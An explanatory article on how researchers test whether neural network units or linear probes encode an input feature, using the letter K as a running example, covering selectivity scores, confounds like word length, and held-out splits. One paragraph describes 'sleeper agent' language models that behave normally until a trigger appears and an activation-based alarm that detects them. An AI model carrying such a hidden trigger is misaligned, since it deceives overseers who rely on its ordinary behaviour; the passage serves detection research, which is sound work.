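# Testing whether neural network units respond to an input feature, with letter identity as the example

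## Hidden units, input properties and the three claims a test can support

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Training determines what those numbers stand for; nobody decides it in advance. To find out what a network has learned, researchers record the numbers while presenting inputs and check whether they match a property of the input that a person can name, such as the grammatical role of a word, the presence of a lion in a photograph or, in the simplest case, the presence of the letter K. The numbers are easy to record, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what researchers can conclude from a match.

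### A small network that reads words

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained a network small enough to describe almost completely. It takes in a list of short words and then repeats it from memory. Thirty input units stand for ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants, so the word "kit" switches on three units: k, i and t. The researchers call these phoneme units but analyze them as letters, although a few of the vowels, such as "ea", take two letters. The units can represent 1,000 words, and 100 of those words contain k, which occurs only as an opening consonant.

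Between the 30 input units and a matching set of 30 output units sit 200 hidden units. A hidden unit, which many papers call a neuron, is one number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Here the computation is

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + r_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if input unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, the $w_{ji}$ are connection weights that training has fixed, and $r_j$ collects a constant and whatever arrives from the network's own previous state, which it needs in order to hold a list in memory. The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $h_j$ is the unit's activation for that input.

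One word thus produces 200 activations. Together they form the layer's activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A set of weights, one per unit, defines a direction in this space. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a sum that measures how far the word lies along that direction. A single unit is the special case in which its own weight is 1 and the other 199 are 0. A linear probe is a classifier that learns such weights from labeled examples while the network stays frozen, and predicts "contains K" whenever the sum passes a cut-off.

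*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, describes how individual neurons in language models often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. This often makes single neurons poor units of analysis, so much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying directions.

The same terms apply to large language models, but their input is different. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, which the hidden layers then process. If "kit" is a single token, nothing in the input marks the K.

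### Selective, decodable, used

Someone who reports that a network "represents K" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a single unit responds selectively to K. Hidden unit 18 of the word network is a clear example. When Bowers and colleagues presented all 1,000 possible words one at a time, every word that activated this unit contained a K, and the unit's activation stayed close to zero for words without one.

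They may instead mean that K is decodable from the layer, so that some probe can predict it from the activations on words the probe was not trained on. This can be true even if no unit is selective for K. The Bristol group also trained the same architecture to repeat single words instead of lists. With a vocabulary of 300 words, it repeated every familiar word and at least 98 percent of the novel ones, yet none of its hidden units was selective for any letter. The hidden activations must still have contained information about K, because the output unit for K uses a weighted sum of them. This makes the output unit close to a linear probe, with weights learned during the network's own training.

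The claim may also be that the network uses its encoding of K, so that its output would change if the encoding did. Recording activations cannot establish this, so researchers have to change them and observe the effect on the output. When Bowers and colleagues removed unit 18, the network failed to recall 33 percent of the words with K but still recalled the rest. The network must rely on some encoding of K, since it has to produce the letter, but this very selective unit is only part of that encoding.

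If a unit separates the K words from all the others, K is decodable, because a probe can put all its weight on that unit. K can also be decodable without such a unit, as the single-word network shows. Neither selectivity nor decodability implies that the network uses the feature. Perhaps the starkest example is in Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached linear probes to a network for recognizing handwritten digits before training it, when all its weights were random, and the probes' error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the layers. The digit was highly decodable even though the network had not yet learned to use that information.

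Trained networks show the same gap. *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov's critical review of the method, describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

A network must contain information about K in some form to use it, but a linear probe may be unable to find that information. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores K, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the improper uses of probing.

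These distinctions matter because the literature often blurs them. Belinkov observes that early probing papers wrote of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the terms, and largely assumed that the network used what the probe found. Some current definitions instead make use by the network a requirement. Barez and colleagues would call a unit a neuron for "blue" only if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output toward or away from blue things when an experimenter manipulates it. They define a "feature" as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. By that standard, a successful probe has found only a candidate feature. The standard is sensible, but many papers use the word "feature" on the basis of a probe alone.

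How much these distinctions matter depends on how the result will be used. A detector built on the activations needs only decodability. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's group took a few pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or by no. They subtracted the average activation vector of one kind from that of the other and used the resulting direction as an alarm. Its AUROC was above 99 percent, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The alarm can work whether or not the model itself uses that direction, but the correlation has to hold on the inputs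 the alarm will be used on, and a good score on one test set does not guarantee that.

Explaining a network's behavior requires evidence that the network uses the encoding in question. For example, if a network keeps dropping the K from "kit", the proposal that its encoding of K is too weak is a claim about use, which a probe can suggest but cannot confirm. Anyone who wants to change the behavior by editing the encoding also needs evidence of use. The selectivity of single units instead concerns how a network lays out its information. The Bristol group was interested in this because they wanted to know why some cells in the brain respond so narrowly.

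### One word for two measurements

The literature makes matters worse by using "selectivity" for two unrelated quantities.

Unit selectivity is how well a single hidden unit's activation separates inputs that have the property from inputs that lack it. Measuring it requires no classifier. On the measure that Bowers and colleagues use, unit 18 scores 0.73 for K, which means that its activation for any word with a K is at least 0.73 higher than its activation for any word without one.

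Probe selectivity describes a classifier and the activations it was fitted to. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define it as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task, which is the same task with random labels that the probe can solve only by memorizing. Their linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. This score does not show whether any single unit in the network is tuned to nouns.

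Current work still uses "selectivity" in the probe sense. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports average selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 for probes on two language models, measured as the difference in AUROC between real and control probes. A neuroscientist who saw those figures without the definition might wrongly picture a population of weakly tuned cells. The network that repeated single words had no selective units, but that does not rule out a highly selective probe.

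The unit sense comes from physiology. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had spent hours listening to a silent cell in a cat's visual cortex when it suddenly "went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* recounts. Cells in this area turned out to respond to lines at particular angles, a finding that *Wider Than the Sky* places at the start of the modern picture of vision. By 1969 Charles Gross and two colleagues had found a cell in a macaque that responded to images of hands. The extreme case is called a "grandmother cell", a name that *Genealogy of the “grandmother cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces to a parable Jerry Lettvin told in 1967. The rival view, that patterns across whole ensembles of neurons carry the information, has coexisted with this one ever since. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy, Kreiman and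 colleagues (2005) reported human neurons that responded to very different pictures of one person, and in some cases to the person's written name.

István Berkeley and four co-authors applied the recording method to artificial networks in 1995. They froze a trained network, presented every training pattern again, and drew one plot for each hidden unit, with a dot for each pattern. Two of the five, Dawson and Medler, call this "wiretapping" the units in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (1996). The dots often fell into bands. Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a ten-unit network that judged logical arguments, in which unit 8 had three bands of 192 patterns each, one for arguments with "or", one for "if…then" and one for "not both…and". These units had a bell-shaped activation function, and Dawson and Medler note that banding was not typical of standard units, which limited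 the technique. Bowers's group adapted the plots twenty years later and found bands in standard units, but only in one of their four training conditions.

The probe sense developed mostly among language researchers. Belinkov traces the first probing studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings. The following year, Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to image networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. Hewitt and Liang disagreed, arguing that a probe is more like a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. They introduced control tasks to try to measure how much of a probe's result comes from its own ability to learn the task rather than from the representation it is given.

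### Why letters

Letter identity is a useful property to test largely because its labels are easy to verify. Anyone can see whether "kit" contains a K. Part-of-speech labels, which are common in probing studies, are more open to dispute. In "pizza rental equipment", a phrase Hewitt and Liang discuss, the reference labels make "rental" an adjective, and a linear probe that called such words nouns was marked wrong. With labels like these, an error may come from the probe, the network or the annotation scheme. With K, the annotation can be ruled out. Letter labels are also easy to produce. Belinkov complains that probing depends on existing annotated datasets, many of them limited to English and to a few properties, whereas a one-line program can label any word list for any letter.

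Letters also reach different networks in different forms, so the same positive result means something different in each. In the word network, the letter K is itself an input unit, so it is perfectly decodable before any processing. The interesting question is what the hidden layer does with it.

The pixels given to an image network already contain all the information about the letter that any later layer can have. The layers can't add to that information, but they can make it easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside a dump of its raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but only the picture would let someone recognize the danger. In ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, they found that the error of a linear probe fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block they measured. If a K becomes decodable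 partway through an image network, the layers up to that point have made it easier to read in the same way.

A language model that receives "kit" as a single token is given neither the letter K nor its shape. If a probe can decode the K from the token's embedding, the model must have learned the spelling from its training text, which makes a positive result here the most surprising of the three. It is also the easiest to get by accident. A token's spelling never changes with context, so a probe trained on "kit" can memorize that this vector goes with a K. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are also fixed for each word. A letter probe's result therefore means little unless the probe wasn't trained on its test words, and the experimenter has to arrange this before recording any activations.

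## Choosing stimuli and labels for a letter

"Responds to K" doesn't specify which feature to label, and letter labels are certain only once that is decided. A unit might respond to a K anywhere in a word, only to a K at the start, or to a few strokes that K shares with X. In the word network of Bowers and colleagues, K appears only at the start of words, so "contains K" and "begins with K" describe the same words, and no recording from that network can show which of the two unit 18 detects.

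That network's stimuli are otherwise ideal. Every opening consonant occurs with every vowel and every closing consonant, so the K words as a group differ from the rest only in the K. Real words differ in many other ways, so an experimenter has to choose them carefully to control for those differences.

### Which property, and against what

Each version of the property needs its own contrast set, meaning the inputs that lack the property but resemble those that have it.

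| Property | Inputs that have it | Contrast inputs that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Contains K | kit, skin, desk | words of the same lengths without a K: sit, spin, dent |
| Begins with K | kite, kept | words with a later K: skin, bake, desk |
| K in third place | bake, joke, bakery | words with a K elsewhere: kite, skin, desk |
| K in any case and font | K and k in several fonts | letters with similar strokes, such as X and R, and shapes that are not letters |

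If the contrast set for "begins with K" contains only words without a K, a probe can succeed by detecting K anywhere. Testing for K in third place is trickier, because the K in "bake" is third from the left and also second from the right. Adding "bakery", where the K is still third from the left but fourth from the right, distinguishes the two positions.

For an image network, the stimuli also have to vary a letter's position in the word independently of its position in the image. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) found the letters each unit responded to most and least, say O and X, and built the strings oxxx, xoxx, xxox and xxxo. They showed each string at five horizontal positions, giving a grid of 20 images with one column per string. A unit that responds to its letter at a fixed position in the image is active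 along a diagonal of the grid, and one that responds at a fixed position in the word is active down a column.

Even that grid can mislead. One unit in an early layer seemed to respond to J at the beginning of a word. When the researchers put blanks between the letters, it responded to a J after any blank, including one in the middle of the string. Ordinary words can't be used to distinguish "J after a space" from "J in first place", because only the first letter of a word follows a space.

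K is a poor letter for testing whether a unit detects a letter in "any case and font", because the capital is little more than an enlarged lowercase k. In *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, an experiment with human readers, Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan compared pairs like kiss–KISS, whose letters look alike in both cases, with pairs like edge–EDGE, whose letters do not. Only the second kind can show that a detector responds to a letter's identity rather than its shape, so an experimenter should repeat the test with E or G. In *Letter representations in writing*, a brain-imaging study, participants wrote one letter three times and then changed its identity (ttt, then P or p) or only its case (qqq, then Q). One region in the left fusiform gyrus responded more to changes of identity than to changes of case alone. An experimenter can make the same comparison with a hidden unit.

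Fonts need their own split between training and testing. Agrawal and Dehaene trained their English and French networks on words in Arial and Times New Roman and tested them on words in Comic Sans, Courier and Calibri, while varying size, position and case. They also warn that a unit selective for O may respond to a picture of a ball, which is why the last row of the table has non-letter shapes.

### Letter frequency and word length

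K is so rare in the word network's vocabulary that a classifier always predicting "no K" is right 90 percent of the time. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a separate probe for each letter on the token embeddings of several language models. They discarded tokens without the letter until half of the remaining tokens had it, so chance accuracy was 50 percent for every letter. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the sounds of characters, instead reports macro-averaged F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

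The share of a probe's alarms that are false also depends on how common the letter is, so neither number gives it. Suppose a probe is right on 90 percent of words with a K and 90 percent of words without one. On text where one word in ten has a K, half of its alarms will be false.

Equalizing the classes also does nothing about length. If each letter of a token is E with probability $p$, independently of the rest, a token of $n$ letters contains an E with probability

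$$P(\text{contains E}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.12$, this probability is 32 percent for three letters and 72 percent for ten. In a vocabulary that is half three-letter and half ten-letter tokens, a rule that predicts "E" for every long token and "no E" for every short one is right 70 percent of the time, without using any information about spelling. The problem also affects rare letters. For K, $p$ is about 0.01, and the two probabilities are 3 and 10 percent. With balanced classes, the length rule is still right 64 percent of the time, because a long token is more than three times as likely to have a K.

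A probe can exploit word length because language model activations carry information about it. Short words tend to be frequent function words and long ones rarer content words, so an embedding that encodes how a word is used also encodes something about its length. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, raised this problem with earlier letter probes, including those of Kaushal and Mahowald. To measure its effect, they sampled tokens with and without each letter so that both groups had the same length distribution, and compared the result with the usual unmatched sampling.

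Matching lowered the accuracy for GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, from 88.0 to 84.0 percent. GPT-2 fell from 79.4 to 75.5 percent and BERT from 69.1 to 67.1. The confound therefore accounts for only about a tenth of GPT-J's margin over chance. It accounts for nearly a fifth of the margin for BERT-Tiny, a much smaller model trained for the study, whose accuracy was closer to chance and fell from 63.3 to 60.8 percent.

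Comparison with the older scores is also difficult because the reported average may be wrong. Kaushal and Mahowald report an average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J over all 26 letters, but Sato and Sasano argue that this is the score for Z alone. The breakdown in the original paper makes that plausible, because the easiest letters, rare ones such as J, Q and Z, score above 93, while the vowels A, E, O and U score between 83 and 86.

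To match the groups by length, the experimenter draws as many words without a K as with one at each word length, and drops any length at which either group is empty. It still helps to report accuracy by length, because the average depends heavily on the mix of lengths. On nanoGPT, another small model that Sato and Sasano trained, the matched probe scored 80.4 percent on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 percent on tokens of seven or more.

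### Neighbors, endings and sound

K often follows C, as in "back" and "pocket", so a detector for CK will look like a detector for K on a list full of such words. The remedy is to test on letter pairs that were absent from training. Sato and Sasano grouped words by the letter just before the target letter and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 57.3 percent, and grouping by the following letter gave 57.8 percent. These scores are low because the model in this experiment had whole words as tokens, which gives it fewer clues to spelling. About a third of the probe's margin over chance therefore depended on the same letter pairs appearing in training.

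Word endings link letters to grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that 12 percent of English words contain a Y, compared with 85 percent of adverbs, so a probe for Y could rely largely on whether a model encodes a word as an adverb. The four tokens their probe scored highest for Y were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". To measure how well grammar alone predicts letters, they trained the same kind of probe on part-of-speech and name tags instead of embeddings. Its F1 averaged 52 across the alphabet, barely above the control, but was 65 for S and 62 for Y.

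Sato and Sasano stripped the endings from the training text and retrained the model. Retraining a large model is too expensive for most experimenters, but they can instead balance the two classes by part of speech or use only words in which the letter belongs to the stem. K is a convenient letter because no English inflection contains it.

Sound is harder to separate from spelling. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) reports a linear probe that predicts the right phonemes for about 96 percent of single-token words from the embeddings of Llama 3.2, compared with 42 percent from random embeddings. A probe trained to find the letter K could therefore be detecting the sound instead. To check, test it on words with a silent K, such as "knife" and "knee", and words that have the sound but no K, such as "cat" and "queen". A probe that accepts "cat" and rejects "knife" has found the sound.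 English has too few silent-K words to train on, but enough for a test.

Random letter strings would break all of these correlations. They are probably the cleanest stimuli available for an image network, but a language model has rarely been trained on anything like them. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes to read letter counts from the hidden layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes did better on normal words and special symbols than on misspelled words, and worst on random letters, though they beat probes trained on shuffled labels for all four kinds of input. A weak result on random strings may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input, so it is poor evidence about how the model encodes a word like "kit".

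### Keeping test words out of training

Matching the words closely isn't enough if the probe can memorize them. In a type-disjoint split, no word or token appears in both the training and the test set, so memorized words don't help the probe on the test. "Type" means the word itself, as opposed to its separate occurrences, so a hundred sentences containing "kit" must all go in the same set.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) encountered both mistakes in *Character Information in Language Models*. With a pool of about 100 words and a random split, their probe for each word's most frequent letter scored 100 percent on Qwen3-8B. Holding out whole words lowered the score to 36 percent, five points above always giving the most common answer. That result was also misleading, because each fold had only about 26 words to train on. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and whole words held out, the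 probe scored 84.5 percent against a baseline of 25.6. The first two scores were clearly artifacts, but the runs also differed in the number of examples and the layers probed, so they don't isolate the effect of pool size.

A split with no tokens shared between the training and test sets can still leak spelling information, since a probe trained on "dog" can easily spell "dogs". Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured this leakage with a probe that spells out a token letter by letter from its embedding. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from RoBERTa-Large, and it spelled 31.8 percent of 1,000 held-out tokens exactly. When they removed from the training pool the 20 tokens whose embeddings were closest to each test token, accuracy fell to 18.2 percent. Also removing every token that shared a dictionary form with a test token lowered it to 17.7 percent. The training set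 stayed at 32,000 tokens, so a shortage of data cannot explain the drop. Accuracy with random vectors was zero, so the embeddings still provided a good deal of spelling information under the strictest filter.

A language model may have separate tokens for "kit" with and without a leading space, and these belong on the same side of the split. Different words can also share a token. Acharya and colleagues hold out words but not tokens, so the last token of a held-out word, perhaps "ing", can occur in many training words. They acknowledge that some of their result for last letters may come from recognizing the token. Splitting the data by token would settle whether it does.

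### The nuisance floor

Matching handles one or two confounds at a time, and each further one shrinks the supply of words. An experimenter can also leave a confound in place and measure how much it is worth. Acharya and colleagues do this with a nuisance floor, the best accuracy that any of several simple predictors reaches from facts about the word alone, with no activations:

$$\text{score above floor} = A_{\text{probe}} - \max_j A_j$$

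Here $A_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's accuracy and the $A_j$ are the accuracies of the simple predictors, fitted on the same folds. One predictor gives the most common answer for each word length. Another is a logistic regression on the word's letter set, a list of 26 zeros and ones that records which letters occur but not where. Others combine the letter set with the length or, in tasks about a particular letter, with that letter. If none of them is more accurate than always giving the most common answer overall, the accuracy of that answer is the floor.

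The floor can be far above the usual baseline. For a word's last letter, always giving the most common answer scores 14.5 percent, while predicting from the letter set and length together scores 55.2 percent. For "does this word contain this letter?", the figures are 47.6 and 67.8 percent. The choice of baseline changed one conclusion. Measured from the usual baseline, half of the last-letter signal at the end of the prompt seemed to remain after the question was deleted, but none of it remained when measured from the floor.

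Nuisance predictors that determine the label have to be left out. Word length can't be used when the task is to predict word length, and the letter set can't be used when the task is to predict the number of distinct letters, because it determines that number. For "contains K", the K entry of the letter set is the label itself, so only the other 25 entries can be used. For "begins with K", the K entry should stay, because a probe should get no credit for detecting only that the word has a K somewhere.

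The baseline also controls only for the predictors it includes. It leaves out part of speech and pronunciation, so a probe could beat it by using information about either one.

Only 2 of 16 models cleared the floor on the letter-counting tasks, because of how the words were sampled. Acharya and colleagues had drawn equal numbers of words for each count. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length alone predicted the count with 44 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 31 percent.

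They first rebuilt the task with equally many examples for every combination of length and count. Length then no longer predicted the count, but the floor was still 61 percent because two other shortcuts remained. About half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about E, so the letter in the question predicted the count with 46 percent accuracy. The answer for a word with no repeated letters is always "one", so the number of repeats predicted the count with 59 percent accuracy.

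The final version allows only words with exactly two repeats, meaning that the length exceeds the number of distinct letters by two. "Drummer", "letters" and "element" each have seven letters, five of them distinct, but contain one, two and three Es. Within each combination of length and count, the letter in the question is drawn evenly from letters that occur at every count. With these changes, the accuracy of predicting the count from length, repeats or the letter asked about fell to around the 27 percent baseline. The floor dropped to 40 percent, and 14 of the 16 models exceeded it. But the test became much narrower, with 405 different words of six to nine letters.

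### Prompt format, and what regression cannot repair

When the word is in a sentence, the rest of the sentence also affects the activations. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* accounts for this by presenting the same 2,300 characters alone and after three lead-ins (one about pronunciation, one about meaning and one neutral), with separate probes for each. Acharya and colleagues use a neutral sentence stating that the word "cat" appears in it. When the task names a letter, the neutral sentence names it too. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" shifted their probes' accuracy on the word's own tokens by up to about five points, so a difference between two prompts that is no bigger than this is little evidence about the letter.

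In the worst case, the format coincides with the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, deliberately set up such a case, copying common practice in research on reasoning. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, gave them to Qwen3-14B, and labeled each problem deductive, inductive or abductive according to its benchmark. A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 predicted the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. A second probe necessarily predicted the benchmark equally well, because the two sets of labels are the same.

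They then tried to subtract the format. A regression predicted each activation vector $h_i$ from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and they trained a new probe on what was left over:

$$r_i = h_i - \hat h_i$$

Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3. The paper concludes that format explains the entire separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Because the benchmark is one of the predictors, the regression subtracts almost exactly the average activation vector of each benchmark. The three groups then have the same average, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate them by. This would happen even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning differently, because each kind has its own benchmark in these data. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the procedure may remove genuine signal,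 and they leave a milder regression, without the benchmark as a predictor, to future work. The experiment does show that the original 100 percent accuracy was not evidence about reasoning.

Regression works better when the nuisance and the target only partly overlap. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses regression to subtract phonemes from the activations of two speech models, and a probe for word identity still peaks at over 90 percent accuracy. When the regression also covers runs of two or three phonemes, accuracy drops substantially on words of that length, because some of those runs are whole words and the regression removes the target along with the nuisance.

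If a letter experiment showed every K word in Arial and every other word in Courier, regressing out the font would also remove any response to K. Showing words with and without a K in both fonts avoids this problem and takes less work than the regression.

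## Scoring how selectively one unit responds

An experimenter presents the prepared words one at a time, records every hidden unit's activation, and then scores each unit's selectivity for K. Researchers use many scores, which often give conflicting results for the same unit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used one score to report that a network trained to recognize scenes contains units that detect individual objects. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used another and found that removing highly selective units from image networks did no more damage than removing unselective ones. We need to know how the two scores relate to tell whether these findings conflict.

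To make the comparison concrete, suppose an invented unit is tested on 100 words, ten of which contain a K. Its activation is 0.9 for nine of the K words and 0.1 for the tenth. For the other 90 words, its activation is 0 for 88 and 0.95 for two. Most people would probably call this a decent K unit with one near miss and two false alarms.

### Seven ways to score the same unit

A **jitterplot** is the dot plot that Berkeley introduced and the Bristol group adapted. A dot's horizontal position shows the unit's activation, and its vertical position only keeps the dots from overlapping. The invented unit's plot would have 88 dots clustered at the left edge, one K word just to their right, nine K words near the right edge, and two intruders slightly beyond those.

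The plot leaves out almost nothing, but it gives no score, and nobody can inspect thousands of plots by eye. Still, it can reveal structure that comparing one letter with all the others would miss. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) reproduces the plot of a unit from an earlier Bristol network that is highly selective for L. The unit's activation is always between 0.35 and 0.5 for words beginning with D, and always below 0.15 for words beginning with B. The label "L unit" is correct but omits this difference in how the unit responds to other letters.

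**Minimal difference.** Bowers and colleagues subtract the highest activation without the letter from the lowest activation with it:

$$d = \min_{\text{K words}} a \;-\; \max_{\text{other words}} a$$

For the invented unit this is 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.85. A positive score is strong evidence, because some threshold then separates the two groups perfectly. But the score depends on only two words, so one unusual word can make it negative. Martin computed it for 9,547 hidden units in small networks trained on flower measurements, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. He set the score to zero whenever the groups overlapped. As a result, 70 percent of the units scored zero, although some were clearly more selective than others.

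**Precision among the top 60.** Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, cropped to the relevant region. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. Precision is the share that did fit, and about 60 percent of the units in each layer scored above the 75 percent that the researchers required. With labeled data no raters are necessary:

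$$P_n = \frac{\text{number of K words among the } n \text{ most active words}}{n}$$

With $n = 60$ and only ten K words, even a perfect unit can't score above 10/60, or 0.17, so Martin sets $n$ to the size of the class. The invented unit's top ten words are the two non-K words and eight K words, which gives a precision of 0.8. Words outside the top $n$ don't affect the score, so it would be the same if the other two K words had activations of 0.

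**Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS).** Morcos and colleagues compare averages:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_K - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_K + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_K$ is the mean activation for K words, 0.82, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean for all others, 0.021, so the unit scores 0.95. The score depends only on the ratio of the means, not on how the activations are spread around them. A unit that activated for a single K word and stayed at 0 for every other word would have a perfect CCMAS of 1. A unit at 0.9 for every K word and 0.8 for everything else would score 0.06, even though it separates the groups without error. The formula also assumes that activations are never negative, which is false for many units in language models.

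**Recall at perfect precision** is the fraction of a class's members that activate the unit more than any non-member does. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used it in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* as a graded version of the Bristol criterion. The invented unit scores 0, because two non-K words activate it more than any K word does. If those two words were at 0.85 instead of 0.95, the score would be 0.9. A more lenient version allows up to 5 percent of the items above the threshold to be non-members. The invented unit still scores 0 on this version, because the items above its best threshold are ten K words and two others.

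**Maximum informedness.** For any threshold $t$, recall is the share of K words above it and specificity is the share of other words below it. The score is the best total over all thresholds:

$$J = \max_t\,\big[\text{recall}(t) + \text{specificity}(t) - 1\big]$$

At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 0.9 and specificity is 88/90, which gives an informedness of 0.88. Any threshold between 0 and 0.1 raises informedness to its maximum of 0.98, because it also catches the tenth K word without adding false positives. At such a low threshold, a K word that reaches 0.1 counts the same as one that reaches 0.9.

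**Area under the ROC curve.** The ROC curve plots recall against the share of other words above the threshold, at every threshold. The area under it is the AUROC, the score that MacDiarmid's group reported for their alarm. It equals the share of pairs, each made of one K word and one other word, in which the K word has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. Each of the ten K words has a higher activation than 88 of the 90 other words, so the AUROC is 880/900, or 0.98. Chance is 0.5, and a unit that switches off only for K scores 0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, not on the distances between them. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses it partly because it is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test and so comes with a p-value. That test is a standard way to check whether one group tends to have higher values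 than another.

The same unit therefore scores anywhere from −0.85 to 0.98, and a researcher could honestly describe it as unselective or as nearly perfect.

### Butterflies in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They kept only the 721,536 that it classified correctly, so that recognition failures could not explain a low score. They then scored 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7).

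In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, and no unit in any of the three layers had a positive minimal difference. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, which unit fc7.255 reached for monarch butterflies. This unit had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90, but at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92 percent of the butterflies did.

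Unit fc6.1199 shows why the scores differ. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 are monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But the data contain 1,241 pictures of monarch butterflies, and the unit's activations for them cover its whole range, from 0 to 95, with 72 at exactly 0. Precision counts only the 59 monarch butterflies in the top 60. CCMAS is high largely because about 83 percent of all pictures leave the unit at 0, which makes the average activation for the other classes very small.

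Many hidden units are inactive for most inputs, so CCMAS can be high for several classes at once. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Its highest precision for any class was 0.14, for orangutans.

Another popular method is to generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible and see whether people recognize anything in them. When Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers, at least 80 percent of the volunteers saw a common object for 59 percent of AlexNet's output units. The same was true of fewer than 5 percent of the units in conv5 and fc6. Even a recognizable image may not show what a unit responds to. For unit conv5.183, the volunteers reported dogs and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

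### Why nearly every alarm was false

Gale and colleagues report that over 99 percent of the pictures above the threshold that maximizes informedness were not butterflies. This was true for both fc6.1199 and unit 3290, which had the highest informedness of all, 0.91.

This sounds incompatible with such a high score, but the cause is the base rate, as it was for the K probe whose alarms were half false. Let $p$ be the share of butterflies in the data, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of other pictures above the threshold. Then

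$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

Here $p$ is 1,241/721,536, or 0.17 percent. An informedness of 0.91 means that $f$ is at most 9 percent. The unit could therefore respond to as many as about 65,000 of the 720,295 other pictures, but to at most 1,241 butterflies.

By this calculation, about 98 percent of unit 3290's alarms are false, and at most 98.7 percent of fc6.1199's are, so "over 99" is slightly too high. The paper also calls this share a "false alarm rate", but its methods section uses that term for $f$, which is a tenth as large for unit 3290.

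The figure alone makes the unit look less selective than it is. The test set has 580 other pictures for every butterfly, so even if a unit responded to every butterfly and to only 1 percent of the other pictures, 85 percent of its responses would be false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of butterflies and other pictures, unit 3290 would be right about 95 percent of the time. The threshold is also an odd choice for a rare class, because maximum informedness treats missing 1 percent of the butterflies as no worse than responding to 1 percent of the other pictures, which is about 7,200 pictures.

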